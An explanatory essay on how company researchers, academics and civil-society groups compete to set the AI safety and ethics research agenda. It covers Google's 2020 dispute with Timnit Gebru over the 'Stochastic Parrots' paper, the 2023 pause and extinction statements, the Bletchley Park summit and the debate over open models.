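# Who sets the agenda for AI safety and ethics: company researchers, academics and civil society

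## Who the researchers are and how a research agenda gets set

Researchers in two overlapping fields study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control, often focusing on future, more capable systems. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability, labour, privacy and power in AI systems, mostly those already in use. People in both fields work for companies, universities or civil society, meaning non-governmental, non-commercial bodies such as rights groups, unions, campaign groups and non-profit institutes. They disagree about which harms to study first and who should decide.

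The companies that matter most here are the frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. An independent researcher is one who is not employed by an AI company. A professor with a Google grant is independent in this sense, though whether the grant matters is a separate question.

A typical question in AI ethics is whether face-analysis software works equally well on everyone. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. The likely cause was the training data, which companies had scraped from a web where men and white people are overrepresented.

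A typical question in AI safety is how people can check an AI system's work on tasks it does better than they do. Researchers call this scalable oversight. It is part of alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to older work on technology and society, and dates their formation as fields to the mid-2010s. AI safety began with alignment and took much of its motivation from Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. AI ethics gained momentum when systems already on the market began to do visible, documented harm. Gebru put the difference bluntly in a 2016 post to fellow AI researchers: "I'm not worried about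 machines taking over the world." She was worried about the groupthink and arrogance of the people building them.

"Safety" and "ethics" are rough labels. Bo and colleagues call them the dominant camps, but sorted the 93 researchers they surveyed into four groups (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) because many people fit neither camp well.

### Employer and field are different lines

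It is tempting to assume that company researchers do safety and outsiders do ethics. Real people fill all four boxes.

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **At an AI company** | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Margaret Mitchell, when she led Google's Ethical AI team |
| **Independent** | Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Emily Bender, University of Washington |

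Bo and colleagues cite Amodei and Russell together for early work on alignment. Mitchell and Bender co-wrote the paper that led to the best-known dispute between a company and its own ethics researchers. In both cases, then, the two researchers share a field despite having different employers.

People also move between companies, academia and civil society. Meredith Whittaker clashed with Google's managers over AI ethics and a Pentagon contract, left in 2019, and by 2021 was working on the same subject as faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) likewise describes the wider public argument as one among many competing voices, not two clear sides.

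### What moves an agenda

Setting the agenda means influencing which problems people study, fund, report and put before lawmakers, as distinct from influencing the answers. If a company lawyer softens the conclusions of a finished paper, that changes an answer. A company changes the agenda when it makes its researchers consult lawyers before they start on a topic, because some of them will choose another topic.

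Companies have influence mainly because they build the models that researchers study. In 2025 they produced 87 of 95 notable AI models, or 91.6 percent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Universities produced one alone and five jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation, so the figure covers a selection rather than every model. The share was similar in 2024, at 90 percent, according to the previous year's index, cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026).

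Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68.1 percent of the total in 2024 against 11.5 percent from industry. Industry's share of the hundred most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable models kept growing. Perhaps companies now leave more of their best work unpublished, but citation counts can't show whether they do.

Money and computing power explain much of the gap between company and academic models. US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021. Eastwood describes this as academic funding in *Study*, an article for MIT's business school. Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone in 2019, though the comparison is loose because the years differ. Eastwood also reports that company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

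Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, told Eastwood why this matters even to someone who only wants to study a model's flaws. A good way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which takes resources. He also contrasted AI with pharmaceuticals, where universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies. In AI, basic and applied work happen on the same very expensive system. His colleague Nur Ahmed worried that when companies set the benchmarks, the field's standard tests of progress, young academics tend to work on whatever the benchmarks reward.

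Outsiders can study the companies' models instead of building their own, but only on the companies' terms. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. They offered 45 through an API, which lets users send queries to a model on the company's computers without having a copy of it. Chesterman and Loy point out that researchers at poorer universities often depend on the free versions of commercial systems, which the owner can restrict, slow down or withdraw at any time.

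The job market also draws researchers toward industry. Stanford HAI reports that 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry and 31.59 percent to academia. This draw may have stopped growing, since the number of new AI PhDs rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024 and Stanford HAI attributes all of that growth to academia. People in AI ethics often have fewer options. Simonite reported in 2021 that jobs outside the big companies were scarcer and paid much less, especially for people without a computer science doctorate.

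Companies also fund research through grants and sponsorship. Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors of the main workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2016. By 2019, DeepMind, Spotify and Twitter had joined them in sponsoring a conference that grew partly out of that workshop. Anecdotes can't show how far such money changes what people study, which would take studies of whole literatures.

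A shortage of money can also steer research without anyone intending it. Bo and colleagues surveyed researchers, who named lack of time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles to studies with human subjects. Running a model through a fixed set of test questions is cheaper than studying its effects on people, so researchers do it more often.

People without money or models can still draw attention to a problem through the press. *The New York Times* covered the 2018 face-analysis study under a headline saying that facial recognition was accurate for white men, which readers could understand without knowing any machine learning. IBM and Microsoft both issued contrite statements about the findings. Seats in policy meetings also matter because officials can only act on problems that someone has brought to them. Staff from the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission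 attended the 2016 fairness workshop, though its founders say many colleagues had thought the subject silly.

Companies also decide whether their staff can publish. Google's managers held up the company's first paper on machine-learning fairness for months while they debated whether to enter the subject. Mitchell chose smile detection for her first paper at Google partly because smiles have happy associations, but she still sat through rounds of meetings with lawyers.

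In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its research process, according to Reuters in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). The review asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, categorisation by race and gender, or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Reuters based its report on internal correspondence and interviews with staff, and Google declined to comment.

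### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead the Ethical AI team with Mitchell. The team had about a dozen members and made changes that an outsider could hardly have made. Gmail's suggested replies assumed that an engineer was a "he", and Google removed the gendered pronouns after a team member talked to an engineer about the problem. The team invented Model Cards, short documents that state where an algorithm performs well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. It also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to public figures and vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

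In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. Nobody had invited their team. That month Gebru wrote to Bender, a linguist, and they agreed to write a paper on the models' risks. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from the team.

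"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" compares a language model to a parrot, which repeats words without knowing what they imply. The paper reviews earlier findings on the energy used in training and on the difficulty of knowing what biases are in text collections too large for anyone to read. It includes no new experiments. One academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road". But it mentioned BERT, a language model that Google used in its search engine, more than a dozen times.

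Google and Gebru partly disagree about what happened in the internal review. Platformer published both sides' emails in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that someone had approved it for submission before the reviewers could respond. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper, had waited two months for their comments, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Both accounts could be true, since she could have given early warning of the project and still filed the finished paper late.

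In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google employees' names off it, and gave her until the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections and told him to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. Gebru heard the list on Thanksgiving Day and sent back a six-page reply.

The following Tuesday, 1 December, she sent two emails. In the first, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory, accusing Google of silencing marginalised people and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they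 made no difference.

Kacholia refused the conditions the next day and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Dean told staff that Google accepted Gebru's decision to resign. Gebru wrote on Twitter, in a post that Information Age reprinted, "I hadn't resigned." She said she had asked for conditions and promised to respond after her holiday. Both sides agree that she threatened to leave, but they disagree about whether a threat with conditions and no date amounts to a resignation.

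Dean said he objected because the paper left out newer research on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. Other AI researchers found this hard to believe as a reason for withdrawing the paper, since authors normally just add missing citations. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that within days more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest.

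Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. Managers may have seen it as a threat to a product. An employee who knew the review process told him that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. But Gebru had also fought management for two years over its treatment of women and Black employees, and some at Google suspected a turf war with other teams working on responsible AI. The episode is good evidence that managers could block a paper by well-regarded researchers without explaining why, but weaker evidence that Gebru lost her job because of the paper's content.

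Google suspended Mitchell next, on 20 January 2021. According to people inside Google, she had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said the dismissal followed her "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google".

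Google then merged its responsible-AI teams under one executive and gave lawyers and product teams more say over research on sensitive or commercial topics. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had edited another paper on language models to play down the problems it reported. Outside Google, the fairness conference dropped the company as a sponsor, nine Democrats in Congress wrote to its chief executive, and Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 Google grant.

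Gebru began raising money for her own institute. She told Simonite she wanted more support for outside research, so that the choice would no longer be "Do I get paid by the DOD [US Department of Defense] or by Google?" In December 2021, a year after she left Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

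## The open statements of 2023 and the replies to them

The disagreement about which harms come first, already present in Gebru's dispute with Google over one paper, reached the general public in 2023 through a series of open letters signed by thousands of people from companies, universities and civil society. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and its competitors were hurrying to catch up. When Microsoft launched a search engine with a built-in chatbot, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today" (quoted in Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*).

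### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came first. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. It dated the letter 22 March but released it on 28 March, and someone broke the embargo by sharing the text on social media.

The institute asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called for governments to impose one if the companies would not agree quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and meant to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing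 power, watermarks on AI-generated media, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, but not for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on sale. Since "more powerful than GPT-4" has no agreed measure, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. The FAQs cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had stopped experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for doing them safely.

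The letter was about companies. The institute blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that this point had arrived.

The Future of Life Institute's own money came from technology fortunes. According to its *Finances* page, Elon Musk, who also signed the institute's 2023 open letter, paid for its first grants to academic safety researchers. The page lists Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor by far. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* profile puts his 2021 gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. The institute says it accepts nothing from big technology companies or from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost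 any task, and it includes Musk's own AI company among those it would refuse.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. Later in May, Struckman and Kupiec put the figure above 50,000. The larger number may include unchecked signatures, since the institute admitted that some people had maliciously added names that did not belong there. It said it had since tightened its verification process.

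The institute featured 111 prominent signatories and listed their employers. About 70 held university posts, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal. Russell and Bengio had both advised the institute's staff on the text. Three signatories worked at DeepMind: Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, who had also co-founded the institute. None of the 111 worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed.

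Professors dominated the featured names, but the institute said that more chief executives (over 1,800) than professors (over 1,500) had signed overall. However, "chief executive" covers anyone who runs a company, and very few companies could train a system larger than GPT-4.

### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, wondered how many signatories believed what they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in conversation.

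Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario raised in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and one of the featured signatories, "disagreed with almost every line". He signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the letter to have an effect on the public. Others hoped to get regulators' attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their rivals were not.

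Some of the interviewees' worries were typical of AI ethics. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that content moderators in poor countries earn a tiny fraction of a Meta employee's pay and get no psychological support for looking at disturbing material all day. Reiner feared that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most states. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. A few shared the institute's main fear. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that even a 1 percent chance of AI eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build it.

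Three quarters of the people contacted for the study did not take part, and MIT is overrepresented, so the study can't show how common each motive was among the tens of thousands of signatories. But its findings do rule out reading every signature as a vote for the view that existential risk comes first.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published the best-known reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR three days after the letter. The other two authors were Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington and Margaret Mitchell, who by then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. They call themselves the "listed" authors because three other members of the Google team had worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper without being named on it.

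They had a particular reason to object. The institute had cited their paper, in a footnote with eleven other works including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to support its opening claim about the "profound risks" of AI with human-competitive intelligence. The paper had warned against language that makes AI systems sound more capable than they are.

The two texts compare as follows.

| Point | Pause letter | Reply |
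| --- | --- | --- |
| The danger | AI that rivals people at general tasks, up to "loss of control of our civilization" | Exploited workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media, power in few hands |
| Who causes it | Laboratories caught in a race | People and corporations that deploy systems for profit |
| "Powerful digital minds" | What the laboratories are racing to build | An imaginary danger, and a phrase that hides the builders' responsibility |
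| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders"; independent experts and governments should have a part | Neither tech leaders nor academics who depend on them; the people most affected should have a say |
| What companies should do | Stop training beyond GPT-4 for six months and agree on safety protocols | Disclose training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out |
| Regulation | New authorities, audits, liability, tracking of computing power | Enforced transparency and accountability, and protection for workers |
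| Watermarking | In favour | In favour, and already proposed in the 2021 paper |
| The future | Society needs time to adapt | Society should choose which machines to build |

Both sides wanted governments to act and wanted people to be able to tell synthetic media from real media. Gebru and colleagues also quoted with approval the open letter's sentence that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions, and added that the academics should not make them either.

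The two sides were still far apart on where the main danger lay. A successful pause would have stopped companies from training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months, which would have provided valuable time if the main danger lay in the next generation of systems. But ChatGPT would have stayed on sale, the workers who filter its worst outputs would have carried on for the same pay, and artists would still have received nothing for the work that went into the training data. The pause would have left every harm on Gebru's list in place, so it would not have helped if the main danger lay in what companies were already doing with existing systems.

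Gebru and colleagues overstated one point when they wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI. The letter does not mention the first of their three examples, worker exploitation and data theft. But on the second, the spread of synthetic media, the institute had asked whether machines should be allowed to "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and had proposed watermarks. The third, concentration of power, is at least implicit in the institute's complaint about tech leaders.

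They object to "powerful digital minds" on two grounds. The first is that such minds are imaginary. The second is that talking about software as a mind "misattributes agency", so that people blame the machine and forget the company that built it. The second could be right even if the first is wrong, since a company that builds a very capable system has still chosen to build it. The institute answered only the first, arguing that no natural law prevents AGI and conceding, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

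In their reply, Gebru and colleagues also trace the letter to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks. They call longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores people whom AI is harming now. This description may fit the institute, but Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest it fits many of the signatories poorly. Gebru and colleagues partly recognised this difference, since the institute's involvement did not surprise them but they were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals who had signed.

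The institute published its answers to common criticisms on the day of the reply. It listed discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration, harm to workers and environmental damage as present harms that concerned it, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote. The institute answered the charge that it was indifferent to present harms, but not the question of which harms it put first, because it had just used the public's attention to ask for a halt to future models.

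Gebru and colleagues were not defending academics against industry. One of the four worked for a company, and their statement described the academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", without giving evidence. They wanted to hear from migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, artists and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output.

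### The extinction statement

The next statement came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners, at the top of the list of signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

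Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports Altman's complaint that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune remarked that the new one-sentence statement had even less nuance. But the statement didn't call for a pause, a law or a regulator, and a company could sign it without changing its plans. That helps explain why the heads of the three laboratories that the institute thought most needed to stop signed it alongside Russell and Bengio, who had asked them to stop.

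The center kept the statement short deliberately. It explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle. The organisers were more open about their agenda-setting strategy in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement to the effective altruism community. They hoped to bring existential risk from AI further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming eccentric.

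Most of the center's known funding in this period came through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that treats advanced AI as a potential global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records just over $4 million more in April 2023, the month before the statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) records a further $1.87 million, which it describes as about a year's operating support. These were general grants, and none mentioned an open letter. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, signed the statement.

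The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had 31 signatories from Google DeepMind, 15 from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic among the first 265 or so names listed on 31 May 2023. These three companies accounted for about a fifth of the names, though a few of their signatories also held university posts. Another five signatories worked in other divisions of Google and two at Microsoft. Well over half came from universities, including physicists, philosophers, lawyers and a professor of infectious disease. The center listed famous people first, which probably raises the companies' share in this count.

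The Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta had signed its statement, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face. Not all signatories were safety researchers. Marian Croak, the vice-president in charge of Google's centre for responsible AI, signed early. By 2024 the Center for AI Safety also listed an AI ethics lead at Google Photos and one researcher at Meta.

In its press release, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that AI was already causing harm and called it "crucial" to address this. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that the world should set up institutions in advance, because the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either. Critics could accept both points and still object to the order of priorities.

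Some objected to the pessimism itself. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for computing, circulated a letter asking government and industry to treat AI as a force for good rather than an existential threat. *Open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good* reports more than 1,300 signatures, including that of Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of technology ethics. DAIR's objection, made by Gebru and colleagues, was that the extinction warning drew attention from harms that were already serious. BCS objected because it was confident that AI would improve every area of life if its makers followed shared professional standards.

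### Bletchley Park and the people outside it

By autumn the argument had moved from the open statements to who would be invited to the first global summit on AI safety, which Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government promised a "small, but focused group" of AI companies, civil society and independent experts to discuss the risks of "frontier" AI.

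The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. Open Philanthropy attended, along with the two groups behind the year's main warnings, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Some of their sharpest critics also attended: the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were there too. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 34 of the 40 industry bodies were technology companies and that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

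On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in a letter that it was "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and AI Now, as well as academics and people associated with the Alan Turing Institute.

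The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that was too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks. The TUC published the full text, which lists the harms they had in mind: workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and police relying on discredited software to predict crime. The signatories also objected that small businesses and artists were losing out while a handful of companies gained power. They demanded that the people most exposed to such harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

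The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Unlike Gebru and colleagues, they did not call future dangers imaginary. Their claim about what to do first could be tested. A regulator that has learned to investigate a hiring algorithm may be better prepared for a more dangerous system, though some risks of future models, such as loss of control, might need tools that a regulator would never use in an employment case.

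The signatories' complaint about the guest list is partly right. The list includes no trade unions, so Kate Bell of the TUC was correct about unions when she said, "Working people have yet to be given a seat at the table." The complaint is harder to sustain for civil society in general, because AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter and were on the guest list. The letter was more careful than some of the publicity around it, and described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited".

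The government's figure of 46, however, makes the summit look more inclusive than it was. It includes universities, a funder, several policy institutes and Cohere for AI, which shares its name with a company on the industry list. Very few of the 46 represent people affected by AI. ARTICLE 19's *AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called the list "far from inclusive" and complained of "a very few selected representatives" from civil society. The count also can't show whether big technology companies dominated the event, as the signatories believed they would, because that depends on who set the programme and who spoke in the closed sessions.

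Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) warned against commitments based on "alarmist narratives". It said that governments often adopt AI as a technical fix for a social problem when the real purpose is to cut costs, and that marginalised people bear the consequences. In Cantwell-Corn's release *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group similarly said that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to automated errors while the government talked about the apocalypse. On this view, the government's own use of AI needed examining, which gave it a reason to prefer discussing future models.

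The November summit's results mostly concerned frontier AI. Ministers told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier systems. They also reported an agreement to test frontier models before and after release, and an official scientific report on the models' capabilities and risks, led by Bengio. Bengio, a professor, had asked the companies to stop in March and had signed the extinction statement with their leaders in May.

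After leaving office, Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, an appointment the organisers of the civil-society letter would find telling. Officials who reviewed the job described him as "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit" in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. The appointment is not evidence that the company influenced the summit, but it does nothing to calm suspicions about whom the government listens to.

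### The statement on openness

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disagreed with the companies at Bletchley on a different issue. On 31 October, the day before the summit, it published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which supported AI models that anyone can download, inspect and change. The statement attracted 1,821 signatures. Mozilla's president, Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, described the organisation to the US Senate as both "a non-profit foundation and a tech company", so it fits neither side of a divide between industry and civil society.

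The signatories asked governments to make "openness, transparency, and broad access" a global priority. They admitted that criminals could abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight private control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also feared that rushed regulation would concentrate power in a few firms.

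The signatories have a good argument about independent research, since outsiders with a model on their own computers no longer depend on access that its maker can withdraw. Their argument is weaker on misuse. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but nobody can recall an open one once thousands of people have copies. The signatories said they had seen "time and time again" that scrutiny helps, but they gave no examples and did not explain whether this applies to a system that might help someone build a weapon. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor and lifelong advocate of open source who had signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he found the question "deeply uncomfortable" for the newest models.

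Some signatories on this side also worked for companies with a commercial interest. They included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from the French company Mistral and two from Hugging Face. All three companies released or hosted open models, and strict limits on such models would have hurt them. But many signatories had no products to sell, including Amba Kak of AI Now, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Buolamwini. Buolamwini had made her name by exposing flaws in companies' products, yet she signed alongside Meta's researchers. The signatories could agree on access to models while disagreeing about much else, and the statement acknowledges "divergent perspectives" among its supporters.

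### How the signatories divide by employer

Three of the year's statements have published signatory lists long enough to compare. The table shows how many of the names each organiser listed first were staff at four large developers.

| Statement | Names counted | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter | 111 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction statement | About 265 | 31 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
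| Openness statement | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The companies were split. Many staff at three frontier companies signed the extinction warning, while Meta's leaders did not, and two of Meta's best-known scientists backed the statement on openness. A person's employer was a much better predictor of which statement they would support than the fact that they worked in industry, and the split roughly follows how each company released its models.

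Academics were also divided. Bengio, Russell and dozens of other professors signed the pause letter, while Bender and McMillan-Major, at the University of Washington, attacked it. Floridi backed the optimists at BCS, and Narayanan backed openness. At least 30 of the pause letter's 111 featured signatories also signed the extinction statement, which suggests a stable group of people worried about catastrophe, most of them in universities. But the groups overlapped. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, signed both the extinction statement and Mozilla's.

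Employment does seem to matter for one demand, the call for a pause. Almost nobody at a frontier company appears among its featured supporters, and a pause would have stopped their employers' main project. But 56 people from the same three companies appear near the top of a statement that would not have stopped any work. Self-interest could explain this pattern, but so could honest disagreement. Altman said he thought the pause was badly specified, and people who believe a pause is the right policy may be less likely to take a job at OpenAI. Fear of the employer could also explain it. Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar publicly asked DeepMind, among others, to stop training its largest models, but we can't tell from the signatures how many of their colleagues agreed with them and kept quiet.

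## The case for setting the agenda outside the companies, starting from present harms

The reply to the pause letter called for the people most affected by AI to help decide what happens to it. Timnit Gebru has built DAIR around that idea. In September 2026 she received a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize from a Stockholm foundation. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) praises her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports that the foundation's director said the year's winners were rewriting rules that "Silicon Valley's most powerful men", among others, had assumed were theirs to write.

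Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell wrote the 2023 reply with her. The AI Now Institute carries on its website an editorial from Nature with a similar complaint, that talk of doomsday allows "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" to dominate the conversation. These critics don't set out their argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems are already harming people, mostly people with little power.
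2. Companies cause these harms and profit from the systems that do them.
3. An organisation that profits from a technology cannot be trusted to choose which of its harms count.
4. So the people affected, and scholars whose money comes from elsewhere, should set the agenda.

Supporters of this view want people outside the companies to choose which problems to study, and they also want present harms to come first. The second claim needs an argument beyond distrust of companies, because someone could distrust OpenAI completely and still think that loss of control deserves most of the research money.

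### Harms that are already happening

Gebru traces some of the harm to the text that models learn from. In *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an August interview with Democracy Now!, she says the internet "represents hegemonic views" and even Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". A model trained on such text learns most from the people who write most online. The face-analysis software that she and Buolamwini tested in 2018 probably failed for the same reason.

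Bender puts more weight on the harms of building the systems. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies are drawing attention away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published in *The Intercept*, adds the use of AI in war to these harms.

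Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that such harms exist. Even the Center for AI Safety acknowledged them in 2023. It is less clear that they always fall on the powerless. From 2019 to 2021, a Danish healthcare platform used by seventeen hospitals ran a faulty model for predicting complications after heart bypass operations. The model underestimated the risk, and as many as 500 patients may have gone into surgery despite being in a higher-risk group. Heart patients are not especially marginalised. But people with money and lawyers can usually get an error corrected sooner than a migrant at an automated border, so power may affect how long a harm lasts more than whom it hits first.

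Even if present harms are real, it is still an open question whether they should come first. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast interview published on 5 November, Gebru described to Duran (2026) a disagreement about this from 2015. She had asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI as an existential risk when there was climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

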